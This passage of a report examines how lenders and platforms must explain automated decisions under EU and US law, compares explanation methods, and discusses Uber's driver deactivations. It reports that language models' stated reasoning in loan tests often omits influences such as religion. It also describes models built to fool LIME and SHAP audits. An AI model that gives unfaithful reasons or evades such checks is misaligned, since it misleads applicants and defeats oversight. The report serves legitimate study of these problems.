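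The duty falls on the lender, but, much as in SCHUFA, a bank that buys scores may not know how the agency calculated them. It will have to secure that information in its contract with the agency. An applicant could also ask the agency directly under the GDPR if the score played a determining role in the decision.

Article 18 also limits the information lenders may use, which could help some applicants more than an explanation would. Lenders must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and verify it where appropriate. They cannot use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health records, or rely on credit history alone. The expert in CK's case named date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind her score. A lender that relied almost entirely on such data would struggle to show that it had assessed an applicant's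 finances.

CK herself would probably gain nothing from the directive. Its definition of credit excludes ordinary contracts for continuing services that customers pay for in instalments, and a basic phone contract is likely one of these.

Article 18 gives borrowers a right to a review but sets no deadline for it and does not require a different employee to carry it out. Lenders may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay, so even a sympathetic reviewer needs a corrected record, new evidence or a flaw in the original assessment before approving the loan.

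### Which countries have the new rules

The GDPR applies directly throughout the EU, but a directive depends mainly on the laws each country passes to implement it. For the directive on credit agreements, member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass those laws and a further year before the rules had to apply. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to report complete legislation, according to *EC Calls on Bulgaria to Fully Transpose EU Directive on Credit Agreements*, a report from the Bulgarian news agency BTA.

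Sixteen countries were still on the list on 1 October, according to the Portuguese newspaper Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). They were Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain. The Commission gave them two months to comply, after which it might take them to court and seek fines. A country on the list may already have passed some of the necessary rules.

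Spain did not adopt its reform by the November 2026 date, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026). Austria, where CK's case began, has a new consumer credit law that implements the directive, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a press release from the Handelsverband, the country's retail association.

The difference matters because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a bank in Madrid refuses a loan, the applicant can ask a Spanish court to interpret existing law in line with the directive, but the GDPR gives her a firmer basis. However, if a bank employee properly considered her application, the GDPR's right to an explanation may not cover her. Article 18(8) would fill that gap, but it is not yet available to her.

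### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so applicants don't have to show that a score was decisive. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days to send an adverse action notice. The notice must state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

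These reasons can still give the applicant little information. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. It also allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's residence was too short.

Lenders have some choice over which reasons come first, because the commentary allows them to compare an applicant either with those who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose a woman scores 10 points for time in her job and 20 for her use of credit cards. Applicants who only just passed average 25 and 30, so her time in the job is furthest below average and becomes the main reason. All applicants average 30 and 45, which makes her card use the main reason. Both notices would be accurate, but she would try to fix different things depending on which one she received.

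In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it added that a lender cannot simply tick the closest item on a sample form. For instance, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of particular purchases would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". The Bureau has reversed much of its guidance since 2025, so applicants are safer relying on the Act and Regulation B themselves, neither of which makes an exception for models that are hard to explain.

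The Act gives no right to have a person reconsider the decision. If the lender based the refusal even partly on a credit report, the separate Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles the applicant to a free copy and lets her dispute mistakes in it.

| | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Solely automated decisions, including scores with a determining role | Any credit assessment that involves automated processing | Refusals of credit, however the lender decided |
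| Who must explain | The company that made the decision or the score | The lender | The lender |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The logic, risks and effect on the decision | The specific principal reasons |
| Right to human review | Yes | Yes | No |

A Federal Trade Commission study published in 2013 suggests what applicants could gain by checking their credit reports. Researchers helped 1,001 people review their reports. About one in five got at least one report corrected after disputing it, and about one in twenty moved into a better risk category as a result. Because the researchers recruited and guided these people, the study cannot be used to estimate how many refused applicants understand their notices or act on them. To find that out, researchers would have to show people their own notices and ask what they would dispute or change.

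### What refused applicants have gained so far

The clearest gain is that credit agencies in Europe can no longer rely on some of their familiar answers. SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both replied to applicants with a score, a vague outline and an appeal to trade secrecy. An agency that sends the same reply today about a decisive score risks an order from the authority. Twelve days after the ruling in CK's case, Austria's data protection authority wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to make its members aware of the ruling (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The letter is not evidence of whether their explanations have improved since then.

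The two women who brought the cases gained less. OQ complained to the Hessian authority in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. SCHUFA said it had already erased the score in question by then. CK had an enforceable judgment in 2019, yet in 2025 her case was returning to a Vienna court to decide what the agency still had to tell her. Few people would pursue a case that long over ten euros a month. Later applicants benefit more because they can cite the rulings in a letter.

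Article 18(8) may help ordinary borrowers more because it gives them a review as well as an explanation, and they do not have to prove that the decision was fully automated. It has applied for only two weeks, and not yet everywhere. Lenders have to document their assessment procedures and the information they use, so supervisors could eventually count how many refusals lenders reverse after a review. Supervisors would also need to track whether the borrowers who got loans this way repaid them.

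## What an explanation method can and cannot show

Lenders in the EU and the United States must explain refusals, but the law mostly lets them choose the method. That choice matters even when the model is simple enough to work out by hand.

### One refusal with two main reasons

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a short formula:

Score = 0.5 × income in thousands + 3 × years employed − 40 × debt ratio

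The lender accepts anyone who scores 20 or more. One applicant earns €30,000, has been in her job for two years and spends a quarter of her income on repaying debts (a debt ratio of 0.25). She scores 15 + 6 − 10 = 11, so the lender refuses her.

A feature attribution divides responsibility for that score among the three inputs. To calculate one, the lender needs a baseline, someone to compare her with.

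| Baseline | Baseline's score | Income | Years employed | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant (€40,000, 5 years, 0.2) | 27 | −5 | −9 | −2 |
| An accepted applicant (€44,000, 3 years, 0.2) | 23 | −7 | −3 | −2 |

Each attribution is the applicant's value minus the baseline's, multiplied by the weight in the formula. For example, the applicant has been in her job three years less than the average applicant, and each year is worth three points, so the attribution is −9. The attributions in each row add up to the difference between her score and the baseline's.

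Her main problem is her short time in the job when she is compared with the average applicant, but her income when she is compared with the accepted applicant. As with the two notices under Regulation B, both lists are correct, but they could lead her to do opposite things. She may stay where she is and apply again later if she believes the problem is her time in the job, or move to a better-paid job if she believes it is her income. Moving would reset her years employed to zero, and she would then need to earn €60,000 to pass.

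Counterfactual explanations need no baseline. She is nine points short and would have passed with three more years in her job or €18,000 more income. She would also have passed if she had cut her debt ratio to 0.025, although debt comes last in both lists of attributions. The factor that took the most points off her score is not necessarily the easiest one to change. Other changes would also have worked, so the lender still has to choose which to tell her about.

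Suppose the lender's record is wrong, and she has really been in her job for six years. Her correct score is 15 + 18 − 10 = 23, so the lender should have accepted her. The attributions and counterfactuals still accurately describe what the formula did with the figures it received, even though the decision was wrong.

Whether she notices depends on which explanation she gets. If the lender tells her that five years in her job would have been enough, she will see at once that something is wrong. But if it tells her she needed €18,000 more income, she will probably believe it and give up.

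### The Shapley formula

Attributions are easy to calculate here because each input adds or subtracts points independently of the others. In most machine-learning models, the effect of one input depends on others. Suppose the lender adds a rule that deducts six points if an applicant earns less than €35,000 and has been in her job for less than three years. On the original record, the applicant now scores 5. Neither her income nor her short employment would have triggered the rule alone, so it isn't obvious how to divide the six points between them.

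The usual answer comes from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find one employee's fair share, you calculate how much profit rises when she joins each possible group of colleagues, and take a weighted average. Lloyd Shapley devised this method in 1953. For a model, the inputs take the place of the employees, and the share of input *i* is:

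φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *d* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

The calculation starts from the average applicant and switches the inputs to the refused applicant's values one at a time, in every order. Switching her income first lowers the score by 5 points, and switching her employment then lowers it by 9 plus the 6 from the new rule. Switching her employment first lowers the score by 9, and switching her income then lowers it by 5 plus 6. Averaging over the orders gives −8 for income and −12 for employment, with −2 for debt as before. These add up to −22, the gap between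 her score of 5 and the average of 27.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that there are many ways to apply the Shapley formula to a model, and that these give very different results. In their view, it is therefore meaningless to claim, as supporters of Shapley values often do, that no other method has the same set of desirable mathematical properties.

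Much of the difference comes from what counts as an absent input. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of zero for each input. A man's attribution for being male is zero if the programmer coded men as 0 and −10 if the programmer coded men as 1, although the model gives him the same score either way.

Averaging over many real people instead of using one baseline avoids that problem, but the analyst must still choose between marginal and conditional Shapley values. Suppose a formula uses applicants' time in their jobs but not their age, and older applicants have usually been in their jobs longer. Marginal Shapley values give age no share of the score. Conditional values may give it a large share, because age helps predict time in the job. Marginal values describe the formula more directly, while conditional values can help reveal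 that a model relies on a protected characteristic through a stand-in.

Chen and colleagues defend both, and argue that the difficulty is not unique to Shapley values. Any method has to divide credit somehow among correlated inputs, and ordinary regression coefficients have the same problem. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it does not help an applicant who receives one list and does not know which version produced it.

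### Explanations of complex models

India's central bank requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons in writing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes why this is difficult for a bank whose model combines several hundred decision trees. The model has no single weight for income that the bank can look up, so the bank has to choose between an approximate attribution, a counterfactual and a sentence that a loan officer writes afterwards.

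The exact Shapley calculation is often impractical for such models. Three inputs give eight combinations to try, but 30 give more than a billion. General-purpose software therefore tries a sample of the combinations and fills in the absent inputs from a sample of other people's records. SHAP, the best-known package, can work this way.

An explanation method can give different reasons for the same decision when it draws different samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran the same method on the same model and the same refused loan applicant. In one run, her top three factors were the loan amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they were her savings, her checking account and her credit history. The model predicted the refusal with high confidence both times.

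Alice's case is extreme. In the data set her example came from, the leading factor stayed the same about 96–97% of the time. But in a much larger set of borrowers, the leading factor differed in 42.9% of comparisons between pairs of runs, and a better sampling method reduced this only to 32.0%. The leading factor was sometimes less stable for confident predictions than for borderline ones.

These figures come from a neural network, which lenders have little reason to choose. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, models that combine many decision trees usually predict better than neural networks on this kind of data. Tree models can also be explained with exact algorithms, which give the same answer every time once the lender has fixed the comparison group. With other models, a lender could fix the random sample so that Alice always gets the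 same list, but this would not make the list more accurate.

Changing the explanation method can also change the reasons given for a decision. LIME, another common method, creates artificial applicants similar to the real one, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. Its explanations can vary between runs too, because it generates these applicants at random. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), a paper on readable rules for finance, cites evidence that both LIME and SHAP become less stable as the data becomes more lopsided, and credit data is often lopsided because most borrowers repay.

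A lender can therefore choose a convenient explanation without lying. A lender that would rather not discuss how it treats people who have recently changed jobs can compare the applicant in the worked example with the accepted applicant, so that income comes first in the explanation. It can also rerun a sampling method until a harmless factor tops the list. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) call selecting explanations that serve the decision maker "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh.

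A dishonest provider can go further by building a model that deceives LIME and SHAP. Both methods test the model on artificial applicants, some of them unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model can recognise these applicants and apply a harmless rule to them while discriminating against real people. For this reason, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that an explanation offered as proof of fairness proves only that someone generated an explanation. Regulators could leave providers less room to manipulate explanations by fixing the method and the comparison group in advance, but catching a model built to deceive would require testing it on real cases.

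### Models that people can read directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. The explanation of a black box comes from a second, simpler model that only approximates the first, so the explanation can be wrong about the black box. An interpretable model is its own explanation. *How Simple Can It Get?* gives several examples of such models, including short lists of if-then rules and scorecards with whole-number points.

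Using an interpretable model for credit decisions seems to reduce accuracy moderately. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* summarises a decade of comparisons in which tree ensembles beat logistic regression, a standard interpretable model, by a margin that was "material but not overwhelming". The lost accuracy also harms applicants whom the less accurate model wrongly refuses. Still, with an interpretable model, both the lender and a regulator can recalculate any score exactly.

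Interpretability doesn't solve every problem in the worked example, where the formula is already about as readable as a model can be. The formula still gave two different main reasons depending on the baseline, a choice that has nothing to do with the model's complexity, and a wrong employment record still led to a wrong refusal. The applicant benefits from a readable formula only if the lender shows it to her and she can follow it. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Łukasz Górski notes that even logistic regression takes some training to read, and that banks use interpretability mainly to improve their own models.

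For some tasks, no readable model can replace a black-box one. Leonelli (2026) writes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes using the language model to read the documents and a separate Bayesian network to do the reasoning. Experts would build the network beforehand by specifying how each fact affects the probability of the others. For a benefit claim, the language model would extract facts such as income, residency and employment status, and the network would calculate whether the claimant was likely to be eligible. The claimant could then challenge a specific fact or a link between facts.

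This is still a design rather than a working system. Leonelli acknowledges that nobody has found a reliable way to turn free text into the network's facts. If the language model misread a payslip, the network might flag a figure that clashed with other facts, but a plausible wrong figure could enter a transparent calculation undetected.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

When the lender tells the applicant that her time in the job lowered her score by nine points, it explains the decision. To justify the decision, it would have to give good reasons for refusing her: evidence that people with two years in a job repay less often than people with five, grounds for setting the pass mark at 20, and confirmation that she had been in her job for only two years. The explanation in the worked example is correct, but the justification fails on the last of these.

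Górski argues that the law should require justification, drawing on a distinction in the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and the reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but doesn't have to describe the brain activity behind the ruling. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a score shouldn't be able to justify its decision simply by citing the score.

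On this view, giving consumers the raw output of an explanation method creates a "regulatory fiction", in which the bank formally complies but the consumer learns nothing she can use. Under guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, organisations should already provide some justification by explaining why the data they use is relevant.

The weakness of this proposal is that people can write convincing justifications for almost anything. A bank could tell the applicant that short employment is a well-known risk and that two years is far below average. This would sound more reasonable than a list of points but be just as wrong. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against false statements. That would make plausible justifications very easy to produce.

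A justification therefore has to be tied to what the model actually did and to a record that someone has checked. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the Court of Justice required an agency to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, which gives some protection against reasons invented afterwards. The risk of invented reasons is a good argument for asking for a justification alongside an explanation rather than in place of one.

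### What a person needs to contest a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual explanation methods rarely give people what they need to contest a decision, although researchers often defend explanations on that ground. They distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, which accepts the original decision as right and means changing your circumstances to get a better result next time.

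Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. She may well be right to find this absurd, but LIME describes the model's behaviour across a range of similar applicants, so she can conclude at most that the model is inaccurate for someone like her. Her own refusal may still be correct. The paper proves similar results for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a method that finds simple conditions under which the model's decision almost never changes. Nearly every model makes errors somewhere, so finding an error for a similar applicant is weak grounds for overturning a particular decision.

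Freiesleben and colleagues identify other kinds of evidence that they think should overturn a decision by the lender's own standards. The simplest is proof that the lender had the wrong facts. If the applicant in the worked example can show that she has been in her job for six years, the lender can enter the correct figure and get 23. It can hardly reject that result without disputing its own formula. To find such errors, she needs to see the data the lender used and to test corrected values.

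She can also offer evidence that the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. Similarly, a student accused of cheating can show the professor earlier drafts of the essay, and the professor will take them into account. Contesting a model's decision this way is harder, because the lender has no formula that includes the new contract. The applicant has to persuade someone at the lender that it matters.

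Disagreement among equally accurate models is the most unusual kind of evidence. Lenders make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models and 30 of them would accept the applicant. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 models are wrong about her. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, and the lender's choice of model may have been just as arbitrary. But since 70 of the models would refuse her, the disagreement seems a better argument for a fresh review than for reversing the decision.

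All of this would cost lenders money, because they would have to train extra models, answer queries and read whatever applicants send in. It might also expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest a decision means little without such evidence, and they question whether an organisation that can't afford to provide it should automate the decision at all. They also say the GDPR arguably entitles people to this evidence already, but this is their interpretation, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on most of it.

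### How far counterfactuals can help

Huang and Grote reach a less negative conclusion, partly because they set a lower standard. They consider information good enough if it shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly ask whether the information would justify overturning the decision, and an explanation can easily fail that test while still justifying a review.

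Counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination. If an applicant learns that she would have got an interview had she been white, with everything else unchanged, she has strong grounds for a complaint. But a counterfactual alone is often not enough. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. A counterfactual could have confirmed that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have had to show that his illness affected the result and was irrelevant to the work.

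One counterfactual can also miss discrimination that another would reveal. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept a white man with the same CV. Finding this requires changing both characteristics at once, and the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of characteristics.

Counterfactuals are poor at revealing mistakes in the data because the lender may not pick the one that exposes the error, such as the five-year figure in the worked example. Huang and Grote would rather have lenders show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct.

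There are also good arguments for explaining decisions to the people they affect. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for the GDPR and expected them to help people contest decisions. These explanations are also easy to produce and understand. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation because people need to understand decisions to speak up for themselves, and she suggests that case workers could help them. Some critics would rather have independent bodies test models, much as regulators test medicines. Such testing may prevent more errors overall, but a model that is right 95% of the time may still be wrong about a particular person, and the testing gives her nothing to use in her own case if she is refused.

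Huang and Grote propose letting people choose the counterfactuals. An applicant could put several questions to the model, with a case worker suggesting which ones are worth asking. This would prevent the lender from selecting only the convenient answers. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend something similar, so the two papers disagree less about remedies than their titles suggest.

The main practical decision is how many queries to allow. In the worked example, an applicant who saw her own score and the scores for three altered applications could work out every weight in the formula. Larger models would take more queries to copy, but answers can also leak information about other people in the data. Some people would use what they learned to game the system, and those who are already well off would probably be best at it. Checking the record for clerical errors first, so that nobody wastes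 queries on finding them, and then allowing a small number of queries seems a reasonable compromise.

### Whether a language model's stated reasons match what drove its answer

Language models can produce reasons in ordinary prose, which seems to avoid the difficulties of attributions and formulas. Many also generate a chain of thought, text that works through the problem before the answer. A reviewer might reasonably treat this text as a record of how the model reached its decision.

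Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested that assumption on seven language models, using loan, hiring and university applications. They changed one detail at a time and checked whether the decision changed and whether the model's text cited that detail as a reason. In the loan test of 2,500 synthetic applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, the text cited religion in only 12.4% of cases.

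In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem when it refused one loan and as a minor problem when it approved the other. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would have found nothing wrong with it.

Five of the seven models also favoured women in the loan test by about two percentage points, usually without mentioning gender. The effects are small, and some may come from unintended differences between the altered applications. The models are older than those lenders could use today. The statistical tests were strict, however, so the method probably missed some influences. It could also find only influences that another language model had suggested testing.

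Newer models show a related problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, and checked whether the reasoning text recorded a decision to adapt the answer. Every model recorded this less often when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. The same happened when the model had to infer the preference from raw documents. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

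The test used opinion questions rather than loans. But a model that assesses claims would often work the same way, retrieving a file and drawing conclusions from it, so its text may be least complete where a reviewer most needs it.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on eleven models. The researchers gave each model a hint to the answer of a multiple-choice question, either directly or in a form that the model had to calculate. The reasoning text remained informative when the model had to work something out to use the hint. This fits the other findings, since a model that has to calculate a debt ratio will probably write out the steps, but it can be influenced by an applicant's name or religion without any intermediate steps.

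Looking inside the model is not yet a dependable alternative. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judged explanations by whether they helped predict how the model would respond to a changed prompt. In one example, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two misleadingly named parameters in the code, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They then gave an AI agent three tools that read a model's internal activity and asked it to predict the effect of such changes. None of the tools made its predictions better than reading the conversation alone.

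Models trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers became better at it, including on kinds of prompt not used in the training. But as Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone with access to the model can make the change and see what happens. Each of their investigations included 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1 to $2. When someone contests a refusal, a lender could afford to rerun the application several times with a different name or religion and compare the decisions.

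## Uber's driver deactivations and what counts as human review

A company that relies on human review to avoid the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions may have to convince a court that its reviewers made a real difference to the decisions. Uber has fought over this point since 2020. It cut drivers off from its app, and so from their income, after software flagged them for suspected fraud or low customer ratings.

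Four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud sued the company in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. The outcome depended on whether Uber's employees had really reviewed the software's findings. Separately, 171 French drivers complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. Their complaint led to a fine of almost €825 million for deactivations in which, according to the regulators, no employee took part.

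### What Uber told the drivers and the court

Uber sent each of the four drivers a message saying it had deactivated his account for fraud. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, only the message to the third driver described the alleged fraud. Uber told all four that its decision was final.

A message like that is hard to answer. Suppose a driver took a longer route because police had closed a bridge, and the software recorded an unnecessary detour. If Uber mentions only "fraudulent activities", he doesn't know which trip to explain.

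Uber said in court that its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that two members of a specialist risk team then had to agree before Uber closed an account. It said its internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond those the software supplied. The law firm De Clercq reports in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* that the court accepted this description in March 2021 and found that the human involvement had been meaningful.

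On paper, this was a stronger safeguard than the AI Act will require for screening CVs, where one recruiter spending a minute on each applicant may be enough. But the description covered Uber's general procedure, with little about what the two employees had done in any particular driver's case.

### Why the appeal court called the review symbolic

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers in April 2023. According to BDK Advokati, it did so because Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced these decisions, and because the judges saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond. The judges concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court, 2023). Fountain Court is a barristers' chambers, and one of its members advised the drivers' lawyer.

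The third driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. The judges thought the interview made it sufficiently plausible that a person had really been involved.

The judges ruled against Uber mainly because it could not show what its employees had contributed. They did not have to find that the employees had never opened the files, or that the three drivers were innocent. A company with the same procedure might have won if it had kept notes showing, for example, that a reviewer had accepted a driver's explanation for two suspicious trips but not for a third.

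BDK Advokati concludes that people must have a real opportunity to give their views before such a decision. That may go slightly too far, since a company could perhaps prove genuine review in some other way. But an interview is unusually good evidence of it, because the driver may know things that the software and the risk team couldn't find in Uber's records. The third driver was interviewed and still lost his account, but an interview is not evidence that the decision was right.

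### What Uber had to disclose

The judges ordered Uber to tell the other three drivers which factors it had considered and how much weight these carried "at an aggregate level". A driver might learn that Uber had counted detours and cancelled trips, and that cancellations mattered more, without learning the exact number that triggered an alert. The legal scholar Metikoš argues in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) that this amounts to a duty to explain the actual decision, not just how the system works in general.

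Uber objected that the information was a trade secret and that fraudsters could use it to avoid detection. The judges replied that Dutch law allows a company to refuse such a request only as far as necessary and proportionate. Uber could not withhold everything, because it could protect its secrets by disclosing only part of the information. The Court of Justice took a similar view two years later in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case.

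The judges also limited this right to decisions that are solely automated. Because a person had interviewed the third driver, he had no right to learn how the software had assessed him. Metikoš criticises this result, since software can crucially influence a decision that a person formally makes. Austria's data protection authority had granted a request for information in such a case in 2020. Under the Dutch approach, a company that introduces genuine review gives drivers a better chance of being heard but may no longer have to explain why the software picked them out.

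Even the drivers who won in court had trouble getting their explanation. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not complied for two of them. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU, Uber had sent them more information about its human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic of the software. The €584,000 penalty equals 146 days of delay at €4,000 a day, and it continued to grow. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business and revenue model.

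### The fine of 824,990,000 euros

The French complaint, which the CNIL received in 2020, took longer. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. On 21 August 2026, it announced the fine for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The table combines the findings in CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) with Uber's answers in Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

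| Reason for the flag | What followed automatically, according to the regulators | Uber's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud, such as needless detours or accepting trips without intending to complete them | Temporary deactivation | Suspensions were usually brief, and permanent ones had human review |
| Low customer ratings | Temporary deactivation, or permanent deactivation if low ratings persisted | Uber never automated permanent deactivations |

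The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. This breached Article 13 of the GDPR, which covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data. The Amsterdam drivers had relied on Article 15, which lets people ask for information. Article 13 is more useful to a driver who doesn't suspect that software is used to make decisions about him, because he wouldn't know to ask.

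Uber's denial covers only the permanent deactivations. Even if it proves on appeal that employees approved every one, the temporary deactivations will remain at issue, and Uber's main reply there is that they were short. That is a weak defence, because even a short suspension can leave a full-time driver unable to pay rent. The denial itself is also open to some doubt. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber told another news site that it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts by automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. This may be loose wording, and neither side had published the full decision in August.

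Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published its own total. It based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025, and the fine is roughly 1.85% of that, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The legal maximum is 4%.

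Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million and €290 million, which Uber is also contesting. The authority says Uber has stopped the violations. The fine covers nothing after 2022, so the practices may have changed because of the investigation, the lawsuit or something unrelated.

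### A working test of meaningful involvement

The GDPR doesn't define meaningful human involvement. European guidelines say that a company cannot escape the rules by "fabricating" it, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Regulators have since added detail. The Dutch data protection authority published a consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and final guidance that July. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a draft, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), in March 2026. Together with the Amsterdam ruling, these documents suggest a five-part test: information, competence, authority, time and a real chance of a different outcome.

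The reviewer first needs information that the software lacked or could not interpret. The Dutch draft describes an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, although a reviewer could see that he had been at the dentist. In another example, software draws the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. If the reviewer cannot take such facts into account, the decision may still count as solely automated. Uber did instruct employees in its protocols to look beyond the software's information, but it could not show that they had done so for the three drivers.

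A competent reviewer knows where the system tends to fail. Someone reviewing alleged detours, for instance, should know that GPS can drift between tall buildings and make a direct trip look longer. An Austrian court has ruled that companies must train reviewers not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*.

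Reviewers may have formal authority but lack it in practice. In one of the Dutch examples, an intermediary that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide for policyholders too often. They can still approve any claim, but their employer becomes less tolerant with each approval. A precise score can also intimidate a reviewer. In the draft's hypothetical example, an interviewer thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, but starts to doubt her own judgment when she sees that the software gave the candidate a 9.

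According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch guidance also calls for manageable workloads. The summary mentions no minimum time per case, and a sensible minimum would be very different for a parking fine and a lost livelihood. The ICO is stricter about timing and requires the review to happen before the company applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. An employee who reviews a suspension three days after it began may restore the account, but the driver has already lost three days' income. Occasional spot checks don't count either, because nobody reviews the remaining cases.

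It is hardest to verify that a reviewer could have changed the outcome. The Dutch guidance recommends monitoring how often reviewers override the system. If Uber's risk team confirmed all of 1,000 flags, either the software was extremely accurate or the team was not reviewing much. Uber could test this by contacting a random half of the flagged drivers before deciding, then comparing how many drivers reviewers cleared in each half. If they cleared more in the contacted half, that would show the drivers' information changed decisions, although someone would still have to check that the cleared drivers were honest.

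Regulators do not agree on how demanding the test for meaningful human involvement should be. The ICO gives the example of an HR manager who reviews an employee's clocking-in data before issuing a warning for lateness, and treats this as meaningful involvement. The example doesn't mention asking the employee for a reason, so a manager could follow it exactly and never learn that the employee was late because of, say, a dentist appointment.

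### The British alternative

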